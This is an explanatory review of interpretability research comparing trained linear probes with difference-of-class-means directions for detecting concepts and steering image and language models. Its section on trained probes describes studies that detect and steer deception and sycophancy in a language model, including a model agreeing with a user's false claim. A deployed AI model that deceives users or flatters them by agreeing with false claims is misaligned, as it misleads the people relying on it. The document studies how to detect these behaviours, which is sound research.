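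The heat maps divide a probe's score among the cells of the grid. Each cell's value is the sum of its weights times its activations, plus an equal share of the constant b, so the 49 values add up to the score. For cars, the ordinary probe's high values often lay on the wheels and the road, while the segmentation probe's were spread more evenly over the car. For buildings, the ordinary probe often had high values in an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Someone looking at this probe's top photographs would see buildings under a sky and have no reason to suspect that one corner was raising the score.

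The response in the corner surprised Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, because a sky detector should respond to the whole sky. They suspect that padding causes it. Padding is the border that the network adds around the input to its layers, and it can give the network information about where in the image a feature lies. An ordinary probe has separate weights for each cell, so it can use a feature that is informative in only one place. Probes with the same weights in every cell were much less prone to this.

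The probes had still learned something the network uses. Moving the activations slightly in the dog direction raised the probability of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. The result was similar for every type of probe but did not appear in every late layer.

### Measuring how well a probe fits its concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of how well a probe captures its concept, including hard accuracy and the segmentation score. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that lack the object, so that a probe can't detect a car from the road around it. The segmentation score is the share of the positive values in a probe's heat map that falls inside the object's mask.

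Augmentation robustness measures whether the probe ignores changes that should not matter. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flip an image, add noise, remove its colour or replace its background, and record the resulting change in the activation vector, Δh. The measure is

R = 1 − average of |w · Δh| / (‖w‖ ‖Δh‖)

so R is 1 when the changes are perpendicular to the probe direction. With 50 training images of each kind, they obtained these averages:

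| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of class means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression, same weights in every cell | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of class means, same weights in every cell | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
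| Segmentation masks, same weights in every cell | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, not far above guessing. The segmentation probe lost only four points, but it started at 63%. Using the same weights in every cell improved all but one of the figures, even though it left the probe with 49 times fewer weights. Averaging the weights of an ordinary probe and a segmentation probe was a good compromise. With the same weights in every cell, the averaged probe matched the ordinary probe's accuracy of 84.8% and had a hard accuracy of 58.6%.

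Some of the fall in accuracy may occur even if the probe has no preference for a particular setting. An object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unnatural, and some objects cover only about 1% of the image, so the new background may affect the score more than the object does.

The other two measures also need a baseline. A heat map with positive values spread evenly over the image would have a segmentation score equal to the object's share of the image, so segmentation scores are more useful for comparing probes than for judging one on its own. The robustness figures are all close to 1, but even a random direction in about 100,000 dimensions would score about 0.997. The ordinary probe scores 0.938, so its average absolute cosine with the change of background is 0.062, about 25 times that of a random direction.

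Of the three probe types in the table, the difference of class means did worst on every measure except plain accuracy. More data did not improve its accuracy, whereas logistic regression kept improving up to 250 training images of each kind. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a single exception has little influence on an average. If 99 of 100 car photographs show a road, the remaining one barely changes the mean, but logistic regression can reduce the weight on roads to classify that photograph correctly.

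### Concepts that researchers inserted themselves

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) nevertheless recommend the difference of class means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, for describing how a network represents a concept. They call it a pattern-based concept activation vector (CAV). They use linear regression to predict each neuron's activation from the concept's label, and for a yes-or-no label the regression slopes are exactly this difference.

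They tested this on three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- In photographs of skin lesions, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- In X-rays of children's hands, which the network had to sort by age, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group.
- They generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All the other parts were random.

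Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each of three datasets. They made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, then subtracted one activation vector from the other to get what they call the true concept direction for each image. They averaged the cosine similarity between these directions and each candidate concept activation vector (CAV). In VGG16, the difference of class means had a significantly higher average than the weights of a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. But the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as measured by AUROC.

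This result follows partly from defining the true direction as the average change in activations when a concept is added. That change equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, so the difference of class means estimates it in any network, provided the two groups of training images differ in nothing else. The more informative finding is that weights that detect the concept better can point further from its effect on the activations.

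The way the images were made also explains why the difference of class means did well here and badly on photographs. The birds' other parts were random, so nothing else differed consistently between birds with and without a given part. Photographs of cars usually contain roads, so subtracting the average photograph without a car leaves some road in the result, however many photographs one collects. An inserted concept can have the same problem. The timestamp appeared only on melanomas, so comparing those images with all the others would mix the timestamp with signs of melanoma. Delzer and Bender (2026) avoid this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* by taking both groups from the same class.

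Pahde and colleagues also show that a probe's weights and the concept's effect on the neurons can point in different directions because some neurons have larger activations than others. Suppose one neuron's activations double on every image. Logistic regression without a penalty halves that neuron's weight, which leaves every score unchanged, but the concept's effect on the neuron doubles. If the weights and the effect both pointed along (1, 1) before, they now point along (0.5, 1) and (2, 1), which are 37 degrees apart. Rescaling the neurons before training brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of class means was even closer.

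Pahde and colleagues identified the neurons that matter most to each direction by taking those with the largest entries, positive or negative. For each neuron, they found the images in which it contributed most to the network's output, which are not necessarily the images that activate it most. For the timestamp, the neurons with the largest entries in the difference of class means responded to the timestamp, while the support vector machine also gave large weights to neurons that respond to other features. A probe can use such neurons to cancel noise, so their top images are a poor guide to what the probe detects.

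### Removing a shortcut from a network

The choice of direction has practical consequences when researchers use it to change a network. The networks had learned to use the timestamp and the brightness as shortcuts for predicting the class. Pahde and colleagues tried to remove these shortcuts by retraining with a penalty on the chosen direction v:

penalty = (∇f(h) · v)²

Here f is the rest of the network after the layer that produces h. The penalty is large when a small step along v changes the output a lot. They then tested the networks on images that all contained the timestamp or the extra brightness. VGG16 had these accuracies:

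| Direction used in the penalty | Skin lesions, all with a timestamp | X-rays, all brightened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 28% | 50% |
| Weights of a support vector machine | 36% | 70% |
| Difference of class means | 69% | 75% |

Results were more mixed in the other networks. In ResNet18, logistic regression weights did better than the difference of class means on the brightened X-rays (74% to 67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction. The difference of class means raised ResNet18's accuracy on the skin lesions with timestamps from 54% to 73%. But its accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%, so the penalty may also have suppressed something useful.

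Delzer and Bender tested the same penalty with much less data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each group where the shortcut led to the wrong answer. When they had correct labels for the shortcut, the penalty often worked well. On synthetic pictures of squares whose background brightness indicated the class, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 51% to 80%. It rose from 55% to 81% on one version of a set of tissue images from two hospitals, but did not improve on another version. Overall, the penalty ranked second among five methods, behind one that generates altered training images.

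These results do not show which direction is better. Delzer and Bender tuned the choice between a support vector machine's weights and the difference of class means along with other settings, including the layer and the way of combining grid cells. They often tuned these settings with only two validation images in each rare group.

Their experiments also show that accidental correlations arise easily in small datasets. They tried to find the images with the shortcut automatically by grouping heat maps of the networks' decisions. In one set of tissue images, the groups reflected a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue. In a set of portraits, the groups reflected background colour instead of the intended shortcut, the person's gender. A probe trained on either dataset could pick up the same accidental correlation.

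### Why do the two directions look alike on photographs?

Pahde and colleagues found that a probe's weights and the difference of class means point in different directions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, however, describe the average cosine between the two as surprisingly high. They left the difference of class means out of their visual comparisons because its images were typically indistinguishable from those of ordinary probes.

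A likely explanation, although it is an inference and not a finding of either study, is the small number of training images. As described earlier, a maximum-margin probe, such as a support vector machine, points along the line between the nearest points of the two groups' convex shapes. Each of these points is a weighted average of the examples in its group, with weights αᵢ in one group and βⱼ in the other. The weights are never negative and add up to 1 in each group. Suppose that every example equals its class mean plus noise of squared length R², and that the noise vectors of different examples are perpendicular, as random vectors in a great many dimensions nearly are. The squared distance between the two points is then

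‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² + R² (Σαᵢ² + Σβⱼ²)

The sums are smallest when all the weights within a group are equal, so the nearest points are the averages of the two groups of training examples, and the probe direction is exactly the difference between them. When the groups are the same size, logistic regression's first gradient step from zero weights is also along this difference.

In practice, the noise of different examples is not perpendicular. A distractor such as road can move many examples along the same direction. Suppose its variance is a fraction f of R², the variance of all the other noise combined. If the probe is trained on N images in total and all of them lie on the margin, the component along the distractor is about 1/(1 + Nf) times what it would be in the difference of class means:

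| Training images in total | Distractor with f = 1% | Distractor with f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With 20 images, the probe stays close to the difference of class means unless the distractor is strong. It moves away from that difference as more images are added, even while there are still far fewer images than dimensions.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report the same trend in experiments, where the ordinary probe's direction and the difference of class means were almost identical with 10 data points but differed with 50. The images synthesised for the two directions were also similar when there were few training images. As the number of training images rose to 1,000, the images for the ordinary dog probe increasingly showed eyes and snouts, and those for the ordinary car probe showed less of the surroundings. The images for the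 difference of class means hardly changed.

A proof by Pahde and colleagues also depends on sample size. They consider Gaussian classes and a fixed direction of length 1. With n examples in each class, the expected margin along this direction is

gap − 2σ m(n)

where the gap is the distance between the class means along the direction, σ is the standard deviation within a class, and m(n) is the expected largest value among n standard normal draws. Since m(n) grows with n, a small spread eventually matters more than a wide gap. In the two-neuron example from Haufe and colleagues, the difference of class means has the larger expected margin with up to four examples per class. From five onwards, the covariance-adjusted weights do.

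Sample size doesn't explain all of these results. The bird dataset had 500 training images per class, but the timestamp appeared on only 1% of melanoma images, and the two directions differed there too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used 50 images of each kind in their main experiments. That was enough for the directions to differ, but the visualisations still looked the same.

Visualisations can look the same even when two directions are far apart. If two neurons always have equal activations, the directions (1, 1) and (2, 0) are 45 degrees apart but give every image the same score, so they have the same top photographs, synthesised images and accuracy. Similarly, an ordinary probe and a difference of class means could differ mainly in directions along which activations vary little between images, and their visualisations would not show it. Pahde and colleagues compared the vectors themselves,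 so their measure can detect such differences.

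## In language models, does the direction that best detects a concept also describe and change it?

Experiments by Mehrafarin and Konstas showed that in language models, too, a probe's weights point in a different direction from the difference of class means. The difference of class means better describes how activations differ between the two classes, but researchers use both kinds of direction for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, for example to make its answers more truthful.

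Steering tests a direction's effect on the model's behaviour, not which inputs score highest along it. That effect depends on the later layers. Adding a vector v to the activations changes the probe's score by w · v, where w is the probe's weight vector. Among vectors of a given length, the one along w raises the score most, even if that direction has no effect on the later layers. A higher probe score after steering is therefore not evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

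### Comparisons of fixed directions

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the comparison to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023). Li and colleagues tried to make a language model more truthful by adding directions to the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Adding the difference between class means worked much better than adding the weights of a logistic regression.

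Marks and Tegmark found something similar for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). According to Bajwa and Poesio, the difference of class means had the largest causal effect on the model's own judgement of truth. As a classifier, it did worse than logistic regression on Llama 2 7B but about as well on the 13B and 70B versions. Sadeghi and Becker cite *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering and detection, as evidence that a trained probe and the difference of class means can detect a concept equally well but affect the model differently.

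These studies compared a few fixed directions at chosen steering strengths. One direction could outperform another just by disrupting the model more, and a direction between the two might outperform both.

### A family of directions with the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems. They tested a whole range of directions and compared them at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. The directions, each scaled to length 1, are

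w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where S is the covariance within the classes and, as before, a larger λ turns the direction towards the difference of class means. In the two-neuron example from Haufe and colleagues, the direction is 63 degrees from the difference of means at λ = 0. The angle falls to 22 degrees when λ equals the average variance of a neuron, and to 3 degrees at ten times that value. Sadeghi and Becker call this average variance τ. They tried 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, along with the difference of means itself.

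The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The truthfulness texts were 817 questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, each followed by one of its true or false reference answers. The sentiment texts were 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. Each activation vector came from the last token of a text, at a layer a little before the middle of the model.

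To steer, they replaced h with

h + a‖h‖w(λ)

so the strength a is the length of the push as a fraction of the length of h. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in how much more probable the model found the true answer than the likeliest false one, measured in log-likelihood. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative next words.

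The side effect was the change in the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. If p₀ is the model's distribution over the next token without steering and p₁ the distribution with it, the change is

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

which is zero if steering leaves every prediction the same. For each direction, they estimated the effect at the strength that gave one fixed value of K, between 0.001 and 0.003 depending on the model and concept.

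Detection was best near λ = τ, as reported earlier, and AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference of means, at values of λ between 10τ and 316τ. The last three columns give the steering effect as a multiple of the effect of the difference of means:

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
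| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe (at 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen) steered about as strongly as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered more strongly than either.

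Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison for both concepts at ten layers in each of the three models. In 59 of these 60 cases, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer towards truthfulness at all. The 60 cases are far from independent because they come from only three models and two concepts.

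### Why the best probe can steer weakly

A simple model explains most of these results. Suppose the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means. The effect of w(λ), relative to that of the difference of means, is then

(a(λ) / a(∞)) × cos(w(λ), μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where a(λ) is the strength at which w(λ) reaches the allowed side effect and a(∞) is the same for the difference of means. At λ = τ, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the probe could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard before reaching the limit. Most of its push went in directions that, on this account, do not affect the behaviour.

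Sadeghi and Becker found correlations between 0.91 and 1.00 for the predicted and measured curves. For truthfulness in LLaMA at λ = 10τ, the predicted and measured values were both 0.74. But the predicted steering was too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen at larger values of λ. In Qwen at 100τ, for example, the predicted value was 1.19 and the measured value was 1.51, so the part of the push perpendicular to the difference of means must also have had some effect.

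In Gemma, the difference of means was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still steered the model. If the scores are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.60 means the classes' average scores are about a third of a standard deviation apart. The best truthfulness probe puts them 2.6 standard deviations apart.

We can compare the two directions' top inputs by taking equal numbers of true and false answers and keeping those that score higher than 99% of the false ones. Under the same Gaussian assumption, about 70% of the answers kept would be true for Gemma's difference of means, compared with 98% for the best probe. Someone who judged the directions by their top-scoring texts would prefer the probe, although it steered less strongly.

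### How far does the result depend on the set-up?

The near-equality for sentiment depended on the text used to train the probe. Sadeghi and Becker had trained it on up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they trained the probe on the steering prompts instead, the direction at λ = τ steered 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference of means, compared with 76% to 100% before. The best directions for detection and steering still differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

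The advantage of intermediate directions was less stable. With the original texts, they steered towards positive sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, even the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds. The difference of means is therefore not always the best steering direction, though it is usually closer to the best one than the probe is.

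Sadeghi and Becker also tested a third concept, whether the model lacks the answer to a factual question. They asked each question six times and took the difference between the average activations for questions the model never answered correctly and for those it answered correctly at least once. Steering along this direction made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the models seldom repeated, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the best probe raised them by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it did clearly worse only in LLaMA.

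All of these directions were calculated with a formula rather than trained. When there are fewer examples than neurons, logistic regression can find a different direction, as it does for image probes. Also, only the abstention experiment shows whether steering changed the model's final answer. Steering can make a true answer more probable and still leave a false answer more probable than the true one.

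### Trained probes for deception, stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio used trained probes to steer LLaMA 3.1 8B on three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. For each behaviour, they compared logistic regression with the difference of class means. They also compared probes that use only a text's last token, average over all its tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token.

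They measured steering in two ways. In one, they steered the model while it processed a transcript without the behaviour, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. They scaled the change in its answer so that 0 is no change and 1 is the change that a transcript with the behaviour would produce. In the other, the steered model wrote a reply, which a second model rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

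The table compares the two probes that average over tokens, on texts unlike those used for training. The steering columns give the scaled change in the model's yes-or-no answer at the highest strength:

| Behaviour | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, difference of means | Steering, logistic regression | Steering, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role play | 0.706 | 0.654 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
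| High stakes in conversations | 0.774 | 0.737 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.825 | 0.802 | below 0.07 | 0.40 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that sycophancy reverses the usual pattern, in which logistic regression detects a concept better and the difference of means steers better. The best detector was a difference of means taken at the last token (AUROC 0.879), and the best steering direction came from logistic regression with learned token weights (0.77). Among the probes that average over tokens, however, logistic regression still detected slightly better and barely steered. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mostly in their final word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that this may explain the reversal better than any difference between the two methods.

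Their steering strengths may also have favoured the difference of means. One unit of strength was meant to move the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. A push along any other direction can only make the two averages score the same on that direction. If the direction has a cosine of c with the difference of means, this push is c times as long as the difference of means, and its component along the difference of means is c² of the full gap, or 9% when c = 0.3. Sadeghi and Becker instead held the side effect fixed, which allowed the probe a longer push than the difference of means, so their comparison is fairer.

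Changing the model's answer about a transcript rarely changed what it wrote. In the high-stakes conversations, pushing along the difference of means at the highest strength raised the judge's rating of the behaviour only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy about arithmetic, pushing one unit along the difference of means raised the rating from 1.04 to 9.42, but it moved the model's yes-or-no answer the wrong way and made the text much less coherent. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check the judge against human raters.

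The best layers for detection and steering could also differ. For high stakes, detection worked best at layer 20 but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, with a separate direction for each layer, so the question of whether one direction can do both hardly applies.

### Detectable concepts without a shared steering direction

Concepts that are easier to detect can still be easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering along the difference of class means was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along that direction. This finding is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result because it compares different behaviours, not different directions for the same behaviour. The thesis also reports that different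 training prompts produced clearly different directions that steered about equally well, so a behaviour need not have a single steering direction.

In other cases, no single direction steers the model across questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas could detect, on new questions, which reasoning states would lead to a correct answer if copied into a run where the model answers directly. They then built a direction for each question from the average of its successful states minus half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the prompt's last activation vector onto it. Accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. But when they averaged the directions across each task's questions, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without steering.

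Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to decide which states were successful, so the direction for each question may carry information about that question's answer. Averaging over questions would remove that information. The probe only has to detect whether a state contains a useful answer, which it can do without identifying the answer.

### Directions and probes carry over to other models differently

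Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether a direction found in one model works in another. Suppose the activation vectors of models A and B on the same text are related by

h_B ≈ M h_A + constant

A push δ in model A then becomes Mδ in model B. A probe has to follow a different rule, because it must give the same score to the same text. If N is the matrix that maps B's activations back to A's, the score in model A is

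w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (N h_B) + constant = (Nᵀw_A) · h_B + constant

so the probe becomes Nᵀw_A. The two rules agree if M is a pure rotation and N undoes it, but not in general. A probe direction and a push that point the same way in one model may therefore point different ways in another. Rescaling a neuron, as described earlier, has the same effect.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, without concept labels. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Transferred difference-of-means directions had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own directions. Part of this loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text.

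Transferring a steering vector between models by the wrong rule could destroy its effect. Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's difference-of-means vectors to LLaMA and Qwen and used them to steer. The vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors when transferred by the rule for steering vectors, but only −13% to 7% when transferred by the rule for probes.

### Which texts score highest?

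A list of the texts that score highest on a language-model probe would be the equivalent of the top photographs for an image probe. Sadeghi and Becker, and Bajwa and Poesio, mainly report AUROC, but some of their other results are relevant to what such a list would contain.

Sadeghi and Becker trained their probes on the last token of each text. When they scored every token and kept the highest score, as *AxBench* does, AUROC was 0.04 to 0.10 lower than when they scored only the last token, for both concepts in all three models. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and spreads, so a ranking of all tokens might partly reflect their position in the text. A probe trained on tokens from every position might not have this problem.

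Bajwa and Poesio report how many texts with the behaviour scored higher than 99% of the texts without it. From this, one can calculate what someone who looked only at texts above that cut-off would see. The last two columns give the share of those texts that show the behaviour, first when half of all texts do, as in the test sets, and then when only 1% do:

| Behaviour | Probe | AUROC | Texts with the behaviour above the cut-off | Share if half have it | Share if 1% have it |
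|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | 5.1% | 84% | 5% |
| High stakes | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% | 70% | 2% |
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.706 | 7.8% | 89% | 7% |
| Deception | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.654 | 1.6% | 62% | 2% |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.825 | 4.6% | 82% | 4% |
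| Sycophancy | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.802 | 1.8% | 64% | 2% |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20.0% | 95% | 17% |

AUROC predicts these shares poorly. The difference of means over all tokens has a higher AUROC for sycophancy than either deception probe has for deception. But its top texts show sycophancy less often than the top texts of the logistic regression probe for deception show deception. The shares are rough because 1% of the honest role-play texts is only three or four texts. Still, if the behaviour is rare, most texts above the cut-off would lack it with any of these probes. The texts with the very highest scores could show the behaviour more or less often than the others above the cut-off.

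The format of the texts also matters. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on identical statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The logistic regression probe over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.974 on a small test set in which the assistant's answers were again identical and only the background differed. On role-play dialogues, where the answers themselves differed, its AUROC fell to 0.706. The probe may have learned to detect a deceptive set-up more than a deceptive answer. If so, the texts it scores highest would tend to have deceptive set-ups.

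In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, successful states occurred more often early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. To test for this, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed everything else the probe could use. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of only 0.55 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes, so position explains little of the real probes' performance. The task mattered more, because probes tested on a different task from the one they were trained on averaged 0.66 and 0.63.

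Bajwa and Poesio also show a sycophancy probe's score for each token of one exchange. The user asks whether to quit a job, and the assistant enthusiastically agrees. The score is concentrated on the words "Yes, of course". These words fit the probe's label, but they would also begin many honest replies to a user who was right. The training data included honest agreement as non-sycophantic examples, to make the probe less likely to detect agreement alone. However, Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well the probe separates sycophantic from honest agreement, so it may still give high scores to both.

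## Do probes find the same features as single neurons and sparse autoencoders?

A linear probe returns a direction for any concept someone can label, whether or not the network has a separate unit for it. Neurons and SAE features do not depend on those labels, so a match between one of them and a probe is evidence that the concept reflects how the network organises its activations, and not only how a researcher sorted the data. However, a probe and a neuron or SAE feature with similar directions can still respond to different inputs, so similar directions alone do not show that they represent the same feature.

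### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared probes with neurons using k-sparse probes, which have at most k non-zero weights. A 1-sparse probe is therefore a single neuron with a cut-off. They trained k-sparse probes for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 730 billion sets of four, far too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the concept. They then fitted a probe to these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated both steps until k neurons remained. For small k, they also used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set. In both cases, they then fitted logistic regression to the chosen neurons.

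Each neuron's output passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so there is no reason to expect its individual axes to be meaningful.

Gurnee and colleagues often found a single neuron dedicated to a property of a whole text, such as being in French, being code in the Go programming language or being a US patent. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the same test raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can detect French very well and still contribute little to how the model processes it.

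Gurnee and colleagues got a different result for compound terms. They looked for neurons that detect 21 terms whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each term, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from word pairs containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three neurons in one layer, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

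This works because the three neurons have few other triggers in common. If each responded to a random 1% of word pairs, all three would respond to only one pair in a million. A probe that weights them equally is about 55 degrees from each neuron's axis (a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58). The probe's top inputs can also differ from each neuron's, because some unrelated phrases may activate one of the neurons more strongly than "social security" does.

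A list of a neuron's strongest examples can leave out much of what the neuron responds to. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", among many other phrases, but in 10 billion tokens of the Pile, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read that list would not expect a probe for "prime factors" to use this neuron.

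A concept can also need several neurons without any superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" has to combine them. Checking which neurons are active together distinguishes this from superposition, because each athlete's name activates only one of them. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about their sport, not just athletes' names, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

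High scores on a probe's own dataset can hide such errors. The usual score in this work is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that have the concept) with recall (the share of inputs with the concept that the probe accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to lower the score.

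### Neurons that read place and time

One can also compare a probe's weights directly with the weights a neuron applies to the residual stream. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) does this for probes that predict where a place is or when something happened.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama 2 models and used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activation vector at each name's last token. Other probes predicted when historical figures died or when songs, films and books came out. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the place probe explained 91% of the variation in location for places not used to fit it, and the probe for years of death explained 84%.

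Gurnee and Tegmark then searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity to a probe's direction. The most similar neurons were themselves fairly good predictors of place or time. The activation of one time neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this activation at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous work, so the neuron affects the model's answers.

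They describe the probe as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents place and time, and the neuron as a lower bound. The probe was trained on the correct coordinates, while the neuron was trained only through text prediction. But the probe may overestimate what the model represents, because it can build a concept from simpler features. Suppose the model had a separate direction for each country and nothing else about location. Adding up these directions, each multiplied by the country's latitude, would give an accurate latitude probe that matched no feature in the model.

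To test whether the probe relied only on separate features for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training it. They defined the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the countries left out, still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Separate features for each country therefore can't fully explain the probe's success, though features for groups of countries might.

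Top inputs give a poor description of a probe for a continuous quantity such as latitude. The highest-scoring places for a perfect latitude probe would all be in the far north, so someone who saw only those might label the direction "Arctic", even though it orders all places from south to north.

### Detecting a feature and representing it

Superposition gives a further reason for probes and features to have different directions. When features are not perpendicular, the direction that a feature adds to the activations is not the best direction for detecting it. Take two features with directions u and v, both of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.2 between them. If they are present at strengths a and b, the activation vector is h = au + bv. Using u itself as the detector gives

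u · h = a + 0.2b

so v raises the score even when the first feature is absent. A detector that ignores v has to subtract part of it:

r = u − 0.2v

Now r · v = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and r · h = 0.96a, which depends only on the first feature. The cosine between r and u is √0.96, or about 0.98, so they are about 11.5 degrees apart. An input that contains only the first feature still has an activation vector along u. The two directions differ for the same reason as in the covariance argument, with another feature in place of the noise.

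The angle grows quickly in a crowded layer. Suppose the detector has to ignore n other features that are perpendicular to one another and each have a cosine of 0.2 with u. The detecting direction is then u minus 0.2 times the sum of the others, and its cosine with u is √(1 − 0.04n):

| Features to ignore | Cosine between detector and feature | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 11.5° |
| 5 | 0.89 | 27° |
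| 10 | 0.77 | 39° |
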